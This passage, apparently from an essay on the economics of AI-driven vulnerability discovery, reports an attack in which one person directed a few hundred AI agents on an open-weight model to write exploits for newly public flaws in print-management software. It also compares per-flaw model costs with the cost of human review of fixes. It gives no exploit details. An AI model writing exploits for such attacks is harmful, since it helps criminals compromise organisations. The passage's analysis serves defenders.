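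Ezra and Zhang describe an attack at the end of August in which one person directed a few hundred agents at print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The agents used a cheap open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Ezra and Zhang were writing for the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, but the example doesn't depend on their view of the market.

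These attackers exploited flaws in a program they could reach over the internet, whereas OpenAI's kernel exploits require an account on the machine first. The attack is still good evidence that criminals already benefit from cheaper exploit development, even without the strongest models.

Defenders can share the cost, which gives them a large financial advantage. One search of the kernel can lead to fixes for everybody who runs Linux, while each criminal group has to pay for its own exploits and loses them when the flaws are patched. But the advantage depends on people reviewing, accepting and installing the fixes, and the cost of their time isn't falling as fast as the model cost. If the model cost per flaw falls by another factor of 2.4, as it did between July and October, it will be about $530. Checking each flaw would still cost $400, at the four hours assumed earlier.
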